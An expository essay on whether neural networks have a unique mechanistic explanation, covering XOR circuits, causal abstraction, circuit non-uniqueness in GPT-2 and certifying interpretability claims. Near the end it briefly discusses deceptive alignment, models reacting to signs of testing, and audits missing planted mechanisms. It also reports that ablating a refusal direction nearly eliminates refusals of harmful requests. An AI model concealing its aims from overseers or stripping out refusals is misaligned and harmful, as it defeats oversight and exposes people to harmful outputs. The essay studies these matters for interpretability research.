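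The two circuits suggest different algorithms. The "not both" algorithm checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, then outputs "yes" if only the first is true. The "one alone" algorithm checks whether A is on without B and whether B is on without A, then outputs "yes" if either is true.

Researchers can test an algorithm with an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables.
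2. Run the network on another input, the base, but set those activations to the recorded values.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and compare the two answers.

Suppose p holds the variable "at least one is on" and r holds "both are on". If the base has only A on and the source has neither input on, the swap makes "at least one is on" false in the "not both" algorithm, so its answer becomes "no". In the network, p drops to 0 but u is still 1, so the answer is still "yes". The algorithm and the network give the same answer for 14 of the 16 pairs of base and source, an interchange intervention accuracy of 87.5%.

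The match becomes perfect if we treat p, u and v together as representing "at least one is on", because their sum is 0 when neither input is on and 2 otherwise. The "not both" algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the two have matching effects under some mapping from the network to the algorithm.

The units can't be divided between the two variables of the "one alone" algorithm, because p would have to belong to both. But researchers often let a variable correspond to a mixture of units. Here, we can change "A alone" by changing u and p by the same amount. If A is on and we copy this variable from a run with neither input on, u and p both fall from 1 to 0, y falls from 2 to 0 and the answer becomes "no", as it should. If we treat "B alone" the same way, using v and p, every interchange matches.

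Both algorithms are therefore causal abstractions of the same four units. Both descriptions can be true, since one system may implement many automata, as Chalmers allowed. Even if the weights are known with certainty, they do not justify calling either one *the* algorithm.

### Trying other inputs

Testing the network on two unusual inputs does not show which circuit it uses, because each circuit matches the network on one input and fails on the other. When A and B are both ½, the network and the circuit of p and r answer "yes", but the circuit of u and v answers "no". When A is 2 and B is 0, the network and the circuit of u and v answer "yes", but the circuit of p and r does not.

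Testing a wider range of inputs does not remove the difficulty, for much the same reason that no finite experiment could identify Moore's sealed machines. Inputs far from the training data add another problem, because training never corrected the network's answers to them. A circuit that matches those answers may be reproducing accidents that have little to do with how the network handles ordinary inputs.

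### Surrogates and replacement models

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to a network's outputs. For example, a bank might train a short flow chart of yes-or-no questions to copy the decisions of a network that assesses loans. The flow chart is a behavioural model, and access to the network's weights adds nothing to it because the bank did not use them to build it. By contrast, a circuit or a causal abstraction is a description of particular components, so intervening on those components can show that the description is wrong.

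Circuit tracing, a method that researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, falls between the two. They built a replacement model by replacing some layers of a language model with a component trained to reproduce what those layers compute. The component has a very large number of units called features. Few of them are active at once, and people can often say what an active one responds to. For individual prompts, the researchers then drew attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another and the output.

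The replacement model is closer to the original than a surrogate is, because the researchers fitted it to activations inside the network as well as checking its outputs. But the features are parts of the replacement, and the researchers warned that it could reach the same results as the original by different steps. It also reproduces the layers imperfectly, so they added a correction for each prompt, and the graph does not explain what the correction contains. Nor does the graph explain the original model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on, because the researchers held them fixed.

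For these reasons they also tested their graphs by changing activations in the original model and checking whether this had the effects the graph implied. A graph that passes is much better supported than one that only looks sensible, though the small XOR network shows that two descriptions can both pass such tests.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

The four-unit network is contrived, and trained networks might tend to have only one good explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this by training networks so small that they could check a huge number of candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, and it computes XOR perfectly.

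They tried both strategies that researchers use on larger networks. In the "where-then-what" strategy, they looked for a circuit and then interpreted its units as logic gates such as AND and OR. In the "what-then-where" strategy, they started from an algorithm and looked for activations that matched its variables under interchange interventions.

| What they counted in the XOR network | Result |
|---|---|
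| Circuits that give every right answer on their own | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations of each circuit, on average | 536 |
| Algorithms they tested | 2, and both matched perfectly |
| Perfect ways of locating those algorithms in the network | 159 |

A single circuit can have hundreds of interpretations because the interpreter has to choose the cut-off that turns each numerical activation into a logic gate's 0 or 1. Unit p in the earlier network takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cut-off is between 1 and 2. Many of these choices don't fit the units in the next layer, but in a deeper network a great many combinations still work.

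The totals make some of this variety look more serious than it is. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. Two of them agree about every cut-off and differ only in the gate they assign to one unit. That unit receives "not both inputs are on" and "neither input is on" from the layer before, and the two gates give different results only when the first is false and the second is true. No input can produce that case, because both inputs would have to be on and off at once. The same network also matches two formulas that make the same distinctions in the same units but swap the labels 0 and 1, which Johnson would call notational variants.

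Other differences are real. In that network, either of two units could hold "at least one input is on", and an interchange intervention on either gives perfect results. Someone who wanted to change this variable could do it in two different places.

Larger networks typically had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect locations for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect location. The circuit counts are underestimates because they include only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

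Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This fits the idea that spare capacity leaves room for redundant mechanisms. A language model has far more to learn than an XOR network, but it also has far more units, so the result does not show whether it has more or less spare capacity. In a somewhat bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should explain why.

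### Mappings that do the computing

When a variable can correspond to a mixture of units, the result of an interchange test depends on which mixtures the researcher allows. Most researchers allow only linear ones, like the combination of u and p. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, given some further assumptions:

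- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as sentences can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a different pattern in a layer, a complicated enough mapping can assign to each pattern the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After an interchange, the mapping can turn the new values back into a pattern that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The mapping therefore does the computing, and the network only has to preserve the input and be able to produce the answers.

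Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. One of their tasks was indirect object identification, a standard test for circuits. The model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one hidden variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They tested it on language models from the Pythia family with between 31 million and 410 million weights.

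Only the two larger models tested had learned the task. But with a powerful non-linear mapping, the algorithm matched models of every size almost perfectly even before training, when their weights were still random. In the largest model, this kind of mapping was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model did not begin to solve the task until about step 3,000. Linear mappings gave good results only once the model could solve the task well.

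Since a mapping can score perfectly on a model with random weights, a perfect score alone is not evidence that a model runs the algorithm. The mappings did not always score well, though. On a task about whether pairs of numbers are equal, the mapping for one algorithm never scored much above 50%, probably because it was not powerful enough. A mapping trained on some names and tested on others also had low accuracy. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

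The result resembles Putnam's argument about the rock, but Putnam matched only a single run, while these mappings have to give the right answer after interventions. Requiring the right counterfactuals therefore excludes Putnam's rock but not these mappings. Chalmers's requirement that each variable have its own physical region would exclude them, but it would also exclude the linear mixtures that most researchers rely on.

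Researchers thus need a reason to allow some mappings and forbid others, much as Newman's critics needed a reason to count only some relations. Sutter and colleagues were tempted to prefer linear mappings, because the accuracy of these mappings rose with the model's own performance, but said they could not formally justify the preference. Other work suggests that networks store some information non-linearly, which linear mappings alone would miss. Allowing only linear mappings also does not guarantee a single answer, since the "one alone" algorithm passed in the four-unit network with a linear mapping.

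### Circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that all the main search methods can handle. They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections between its components and searched for small sets of connections that can do a task with everything else set to zero. They call such a set a sheaf, to distinguish it from a circuit tested while the rest of the model runs on substitute values.

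After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. For indirect object identification, this produced two sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both scored the right name higher every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in at least one of them. On eight other tasks, most of them about grammar, pairs of sheaves had accuracies between 91% and 100% and overlaps between 5% and 11%.

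These results are strong evidence against reading the output of one search as the mechanism for a task, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 has no preferred mechanism. Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to chance, but it amounts to 96 connections, and two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. The difference from chance is much clearer across 20 searches. The sheaves from all 20 included the same 11 connections, while 20 random selections this small would almost never all share even one.

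Those 11 connections alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time. Just three of them, which form a path from the input through two components to the output, were right 86.7% of the time. When the researchers removed these three from the sheaves they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the same as guessing. A new search that had to avoid all three found no sheaf above 80%. These results strongly suggest that the sheaves share a common core.

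Chen and colleagues give two reasons for denying that the core is indispensable:

- Removing any one of its connections from the otherwise intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or more. But removing any two cut it to about 31%. This is surprising for a simple path, where one cut should already stop the signal, and it suggests that the connections matter in some way that the path does not capture.
- They divided the prompts by the order of the names and found accurate sheaves for each group that avoided the core. But within one group the answer is always the first name mentioned, and within the other it is always the second. A sheaf could pass either test by position alone, without working out which name occurs only once, so it may not be doing the original task.

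Agreement between circuits also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. With a different search method, Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% when they only had to favour the right name and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Part of the variation therefore comes from the weaker requirement. Other differences are harder to justify. One method found different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts, and another did so when they changed the order in which it examined components of the same layer.

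The researchers also give a mathematical argument for expecting rival circuits. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that, under their assumptions, two different circuits in a large enough model must have nearly the same effect on the output. But these two might share most of their connections. The main theorem, which is about circuits with little overlap, assumes that two such circuits with matching effects exist, and the evidence for this comes from the experiments.

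### How many neurons it takes to change an answer

Some demonstrations involve a few neurons rather than a whole circuit. In one that the interpretability company Goodfire described in 2026, researchers removed 18 neurons from a language model and asked it a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. The model instead answered "Simba", the film's hero. Removing 18 random neurons did not have this effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied how much can be learned from such a result, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which have few enough subsets (4,096) to test every one.

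In the first experiment, a model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The effect also carried over to new questions. The model therefore depended on the selected neurons, but apparently not for anything specific to the country in the question. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The zeroing results alone might suggest that the neurons hold information about capitals, so the conclusion depends on the value that replaces the activation, as with p in the XOR network.

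The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone, whose answer here is Simba. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, this made the model prefer the answer to the first step. Copying the activations of random neurons never did. The whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, 4, 7 or 8 neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference.

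Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. The study is small, its models have at most 1.7 billion weights, and its interventions affect only the last position in the prompt. It also considers only neurons with strong individual effects, so it may miss some that matter only in combination.

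Finding two separate subsets does not show that a model has two mechanisms. If a committee of 12 needs four votes to block a proposal, three separate groups of four can each block it under the same voting procedure. The neurons behaved rather like these voters. The sum of their individual effects, scaled down a little, predicted the effects of whole subsets quite well, and a model that was nearly undecided needed fewer neurons to change its answer. A description of how the contributions add up could be correct and complete for these 12 neurons, even though no particular four are "the" neurons for Simba.

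## Which claims about a network's mechanism can be settled

Yavuz's experiment showed that, in one of the models, at least one group of four neurons was enough to change the answer to "Simba". That is true however many such groups there are. Researchers who accept that a network has several correct descriptions can look for claims like this, which don't require choosing among those descriptions.

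### What it costs to settle a claim

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out which claims about a mechanism can be established with a finite number of experiments. Their paper, *Same behavior, different mechanism*, is a recent preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check its proofs.

An experimenter runs one trial after another and may stop at any point to assert the claim. He et al. call the stopping rule a certificate if an experimenter who follows it has at most an α chance of ever asserting a false claim, whatever the mechanism is. They usually set α at 0.05.

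A trial gives evidence against a rival mechanism if its result is more probable under the true mechanism than under the rival. One measure of this evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The information distance, D\*, is the average evidence per trial against the rival for which this average is lowest, among all rivals that would make the claim false, when the experimenter divides the trials among the available experiments in the best possible way.

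If D\* is zero, no certificate has more than an α chance of ever asserting the claim, even if the claim is true. If D\* is above zero, the experimenter can certify the claim, but a certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs at least this many trials on average:

log(1/α) / D\*

For example, one network has six hidden units, reads a string of 0s and 1s, and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Interchange interventions test whether a set of units carries this information. Each trial copies the units' values from a run on one string, the source, into a run on another. The trial succeeds if the network then answers as if the second run had begun with the source string. The claim is that some set of at most three units succeeds in more than 90% of trials.

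Suppose the best set succeeds 94% of the time, and the experimenter spends every trial on it. The hardest rival to rule out is a mechanism in which this set succeeds exactly 90% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the average evidence from a trial is:

D\* = 0.94 log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102

Since log(1/0.05) is about 3, the experimenter needs at least 293 trials on average. The method used by He and colleagues needs more, partly because it has to find the best set among 42 candidates.

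| Success rate of the best set | Minimum average number of trials | Median number with their method |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |

Halving the gap between the success rate and the 90% threshold means that establishing the claim takes about four times as much evidence. The claim is the same in every row, so readers can't tell from its wording how much evidence it needs.

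Researchers more often measure success rates on a fixed batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set passes. He and colleagues tested this method on language models, using claims that were false by half a percentage point. They accepted the false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

### Twins with the same outputs

He and colleagues also built two networks for which D\* is exactly zero. Each has four units that are either on or off. In the recurrent network, each unit receives input from the other three and should turn on when an odd number of them are on. The units make random errors, following this rule 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The other network is a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel only one way. Its first unit switches at random, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly about 69.7% of the time.

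The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads an output two steps later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain. In the recurrent network, unit 1's starting state reaches the output by three routes, one through each of the other units. The other units' starting states each reach it by two routes and cancel out. Without errors, the output would therefore always equal the input.

A unit that is right with probability p multiplies the strength of the link between input and output by 2p − 1. The signal in the recurrent network depends on four unit updates, whose factors multiply to 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70, or about 0.155. The chain makes two copies, each with a factor of 0.394, and 0.394 × 0.394 is also about 0.155. In both networks the output therefore matches the input 57.8% of the time, regardless of the other units' starting states.

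These trials cannot show which network is in the box, however many are run. If the experimenter also records one suitable interior unit, the evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials on average. An outside observer could also tell the networks apart by reading their outputs after one or three steps, because the outputs match only after two.

An engineer can do the same for any recurrent network of this type and any chosen delay by making a separate copy of all the units for each time step and connecting each copy to the next, so that nothing feeds back. Integrated information theory, which is disputed, identifies consciousness with a property of a system's causal organisation. Under the theory, the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of this property and the chain has none, so someone who accepts it can't judge whether a system is conscious from behaviour alone.

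Recording only some of a network's units can also leave its mechanism undetermined. In a five-unit network of the same kind with two unrecorded units, the recordings depend only on the product of those units' 2p − 1 factors. Factors of 0.8 and 0.4 give the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, however long the experimenter watches. The experimenter can tell the two cases apart by setting one of the unrecorded units and recording what follows.

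### Circuit sizes in trained networks

He and colleagues trained 30 networks on the odd-or-even task, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They defined a network's circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that passes the 90% threshold. Ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had three and one had four. The parity machine predicts the answers of all 30 but does not show these differences.

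Language models differed too. For indirect object identification, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Five models with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, needed only two. GPT-2 small's best three heads succeeded 90.5% of the time, so its circuit size would have been four with a threshold of 91%, and the size is a fact about the model only once the threshold is stated.

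The researchers then tested seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion weights, on up to three tasks each. Before running the final trials, they wrote down each claim and predicted how many interventions certifying it would take. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the claims.

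This is good evidence that researchers can confirm such claims and predict the resources they will need. We can learn little from it about how many published claims about circuits are true, because He and colleagues registered only claims that a pilot study had already supported, and ran only the trials they had the resources for.

The work needed to settle a claim also depends on its logical form. One example is enough to prove that some set of at most three heads passes the threshold, but proving that no smaller set passes means ruling out every individual head and every pair. Testing all the pairs in a model took about 110,000 to 330,000 interventions. For six of the sixteen combinations of model and task, the researchers could prove both claims and so establish the exact size of the smallest passing set. In one family of models, recalling a country's capital took exactly two heads in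 the model with 1.5 billion weights, but exactly three in both a smaller model and a larger one.

A certified size is far from a full account of the mechanism. The heads can carry an answer from one prompt to another, but the size does not show how they obtain it or what the rest of the model contributes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also distinguishes four meanings of "smallest", using a small network that combines five components by XOR. One component gives the right answer alone, and the other four form two pairs whose members cancel each other out. Suppose a search starts with the essential component and a pair whose members are sometimes on, then tries removing one component at a time. Removing either member of the pair alone makes some answers wrong, so the search stops at three components, although one is enough.

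### Different circuits for the same job

A researcher who finds two circuits for a task may not need to choose between them if they are samples of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying how common the words in a task were. Their models saw five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and had to repeat the target. Each sequence used words from only one of four frequency bands, except in a control condition that mixed the bands.

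A search method found circuits by removing connections whose loss barely changes a model's output. Three searches in each of five conditions, on each of five Pythia models, produced 75 circuits. Circuits from different word-frequency bands had different connections, and circuits for rarer words were larger. Someone who compared only the connections might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

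Makou and colleagues instead tested whether the circuits were interchangeable. Connections found in only one band's circuit also helped with words from other bands. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between runs on rare and common words did not disrupt the copying. Repeated searches within a single band also found different connections, so the search itself produced much of the variation.

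A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one. The researchers therefore trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, they first confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different components, and their tests then detected the difference. The tests could still miss very small advantages, or differences at particular word positions or inside a component.

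This result is consistent with the low overlaps in GPT-2. Chen and colleagues call a task's circuits strongly non-unique if two of them work nearly as well as the full model but share few connections, and such circuits can still be interchangeable. But interchangeable circuits need not use the same steps. The two circuits in the four-unit XOR network are interchangeable on its four ordinary inputs but suggest different algorithms. Makou and colleagues have good evidence that their models treat rare and common words alike, but weaker evidence that every circuit they found describes the same algorithm.

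Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define sameness for the algorithms themselves. Two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva approximate the test in three steps:

1. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged.
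2. They compare a model's activations with those of its own variant and with those of the other model.
3. They calculate a score, which is 1 if the variant is the closer match only half the time and 0 if it always is.

A high score means that the other model is about as similar to the first model as another version of the first model would be. The researchers never have to say what the algorithm is.

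The method was tested on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The test used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

For indirect object identification, similarity scores averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models and 0.92 among Pythia models, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to one many times its size.

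The method depends on the level of detail at which the researcher describes an algorithm. Every successful network implements an algorithm described only as "turn the input into the right answer", but almost no two networks share one that specifies every weight. The researcher must also find a circuit before altering the components outside it. In the XOR network, p and r lie outside one circuit but make up the other, so the permitted variants depend on which circuit the researcher found first.

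Some networks may have fewer equivalent circuits than others. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports experiments on small networks that compute logical functions. Wider hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits, as Méloux and colleagues also found. Training methods that encourage a network to use few connections were only weakly linked to uniqueness. Task complexity was a strong predictor of uniqueness. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits.

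### Matching the claim to the evidence

Disputes over "the" mechanism often arise because researchers claim more than their experiments showed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, and illustrates them with a model that refuses harmful requests.

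| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Do certain activations go with refusal? | We can predict refusal from them | Whether the model uses them to refuse |
| Interventional | Does changing them alter how often the model refuses? | They affect refusal under the tested conditions | Whether they are the only mechanism, or work for new prompts |
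| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would changing them have made it refuse? | They would have changed this response | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

Evidence from one level generally does not settle a claim at a higher level. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observations alone cannot answer some questions about interventions and counterfactuals. For instance, some activations in a language model might predict refusal only because an earlier layer influences both.

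If copying a set of activations makes a model refuse, the set is enough to produce refusal, but it may not be necessary, because other sets may produce refusal too. Whether a component is necessary also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. In the XOR network, for example, unit r is needed only while p stays in place.

Counterfactual claims about a single response are easier to check in a neural network than in a patient, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. They still have to decide whether to let later components react to the change, and a result on one prompt is weak evidence about other prompts.

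In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the level of evidence each method provides with the level the claim's wording suggests. They found that readers could take about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

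Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, divide the work differently, drawing on the history of neuroscience. They start from the warning that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and add five principles:

- Treat the choice of neurons, circuits or larger patterns as a hypothesis, since the behaviour may be organised at another level.
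- Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.
- Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
- Find out how the parts depend on one another, as well as what each does.
- Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, and then reconsider the original choice of parts.

Experiments on zebra finches show why the third principle matters. Briefly silencing a certain region of the bird's brain immediately impairs its singing, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the bird recovers its song. The sudden loss apparently disrupts other regions that can function without this one, so the silencing experiment alone would give a misleading idea of what the region does.

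A 2016 experiment on mice illustrates the fourth. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity on both sides of one brain region predicts what it will do. Each side might maintain this activity independently, the two might back each other up, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the wait. The researchers conclude that either side can maintain this activity and help restore it in the other, which neither result would have shown alone.

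Matching claims to evidence in this way helps a researcher work out which experiment would distinguish between two descriptions that fit a network, though it does not reduce the number of descriptions that fit. Hu and colleagues add that a mechanism in a model is only a hypothesis about whatever the model learned from. Even a complete account of how Centaur works internally would need separate experiments on people before it counted as an account of human choice.

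### Settling for prediction and control

Some researchers take an instrumentalist approach to networks whose internals they can inspect, and would rather not look for the correct description at all. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would help with a practical goal, and judge methods by their results.

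The case for this view is strong when the goal is to change behaviour. In five language models, He and colleagues found a direction (a particular mixture of activations) that affected refusal. Removing it reduced the models' refusal rates on 572 harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Adding a direction of this kind made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. Anyone who wants to control refusal can use this result without knowing whether the direction is the only mechanism or whether the model "represents" refusal in a deeper sense.

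Practical tests also guard against accepting an explanation because it is appealing. A method may divide activations into features that people can easily name but still reveal little about how the model works. If two descriptions support all the same predictions and interventions, either works equally well in practice.

A tool that passes its tests can still fail when conditions change. Suppose a company trains a detector to recognise false statements from a model's activations, and the false statements in its examples all concern unfamiliar places. The detector may have learned to recognise unfamiliarity instead, in which case it will fail when the model makes a false statement about Paris. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test supports a wider conclusion only if it could not also be explained by something that would fail at the real goal. They cite edits to models that stopped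 working when someone rephrased the question. A pragmatist can reply by testing more widely, which is sensible but requires some idea of which conditions might matter.

The pragmatist's approach misses more when someone needs to know whether a hidden process exists. A pragmatist who tests the 204-state rival to the parity machine for only 100 inputs will find no predictions to improve and nothing to correct. Someone who examines the rival's states could find that it also counts its inputs, and see what happens when the count reaches 101.

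Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about language models in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and then try to provoke bad behaviour, but these measures may miss deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its trainers want while pursuing a different aim. Barez and colleagues also doubt whether present methods for studying a model's insides can find such failures.

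A pragmatist could test a method for finding hidden processes by planting one in a model and checking whether the method finds it. This would be a useful test, though a process that arises in ordinary training might look quite different from a planted one. Researchers have already warned that audits can miss planted mechanisms.

Researchers may need only one good example to prove that a hidden process exists, such as a set of components that responds to signs of testing and changes the model's behaviour when altered. To prove that there is no such process, they have to rule out every candidate, which means first saying what counts as one. Sutter and colleagues showed that if researchers allow any mapping from activations to variables, they can find almost any process in almost any network. Researchers who consider only pairs of attention heads can test every pair, but they could miss a process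 spread over ten heads.
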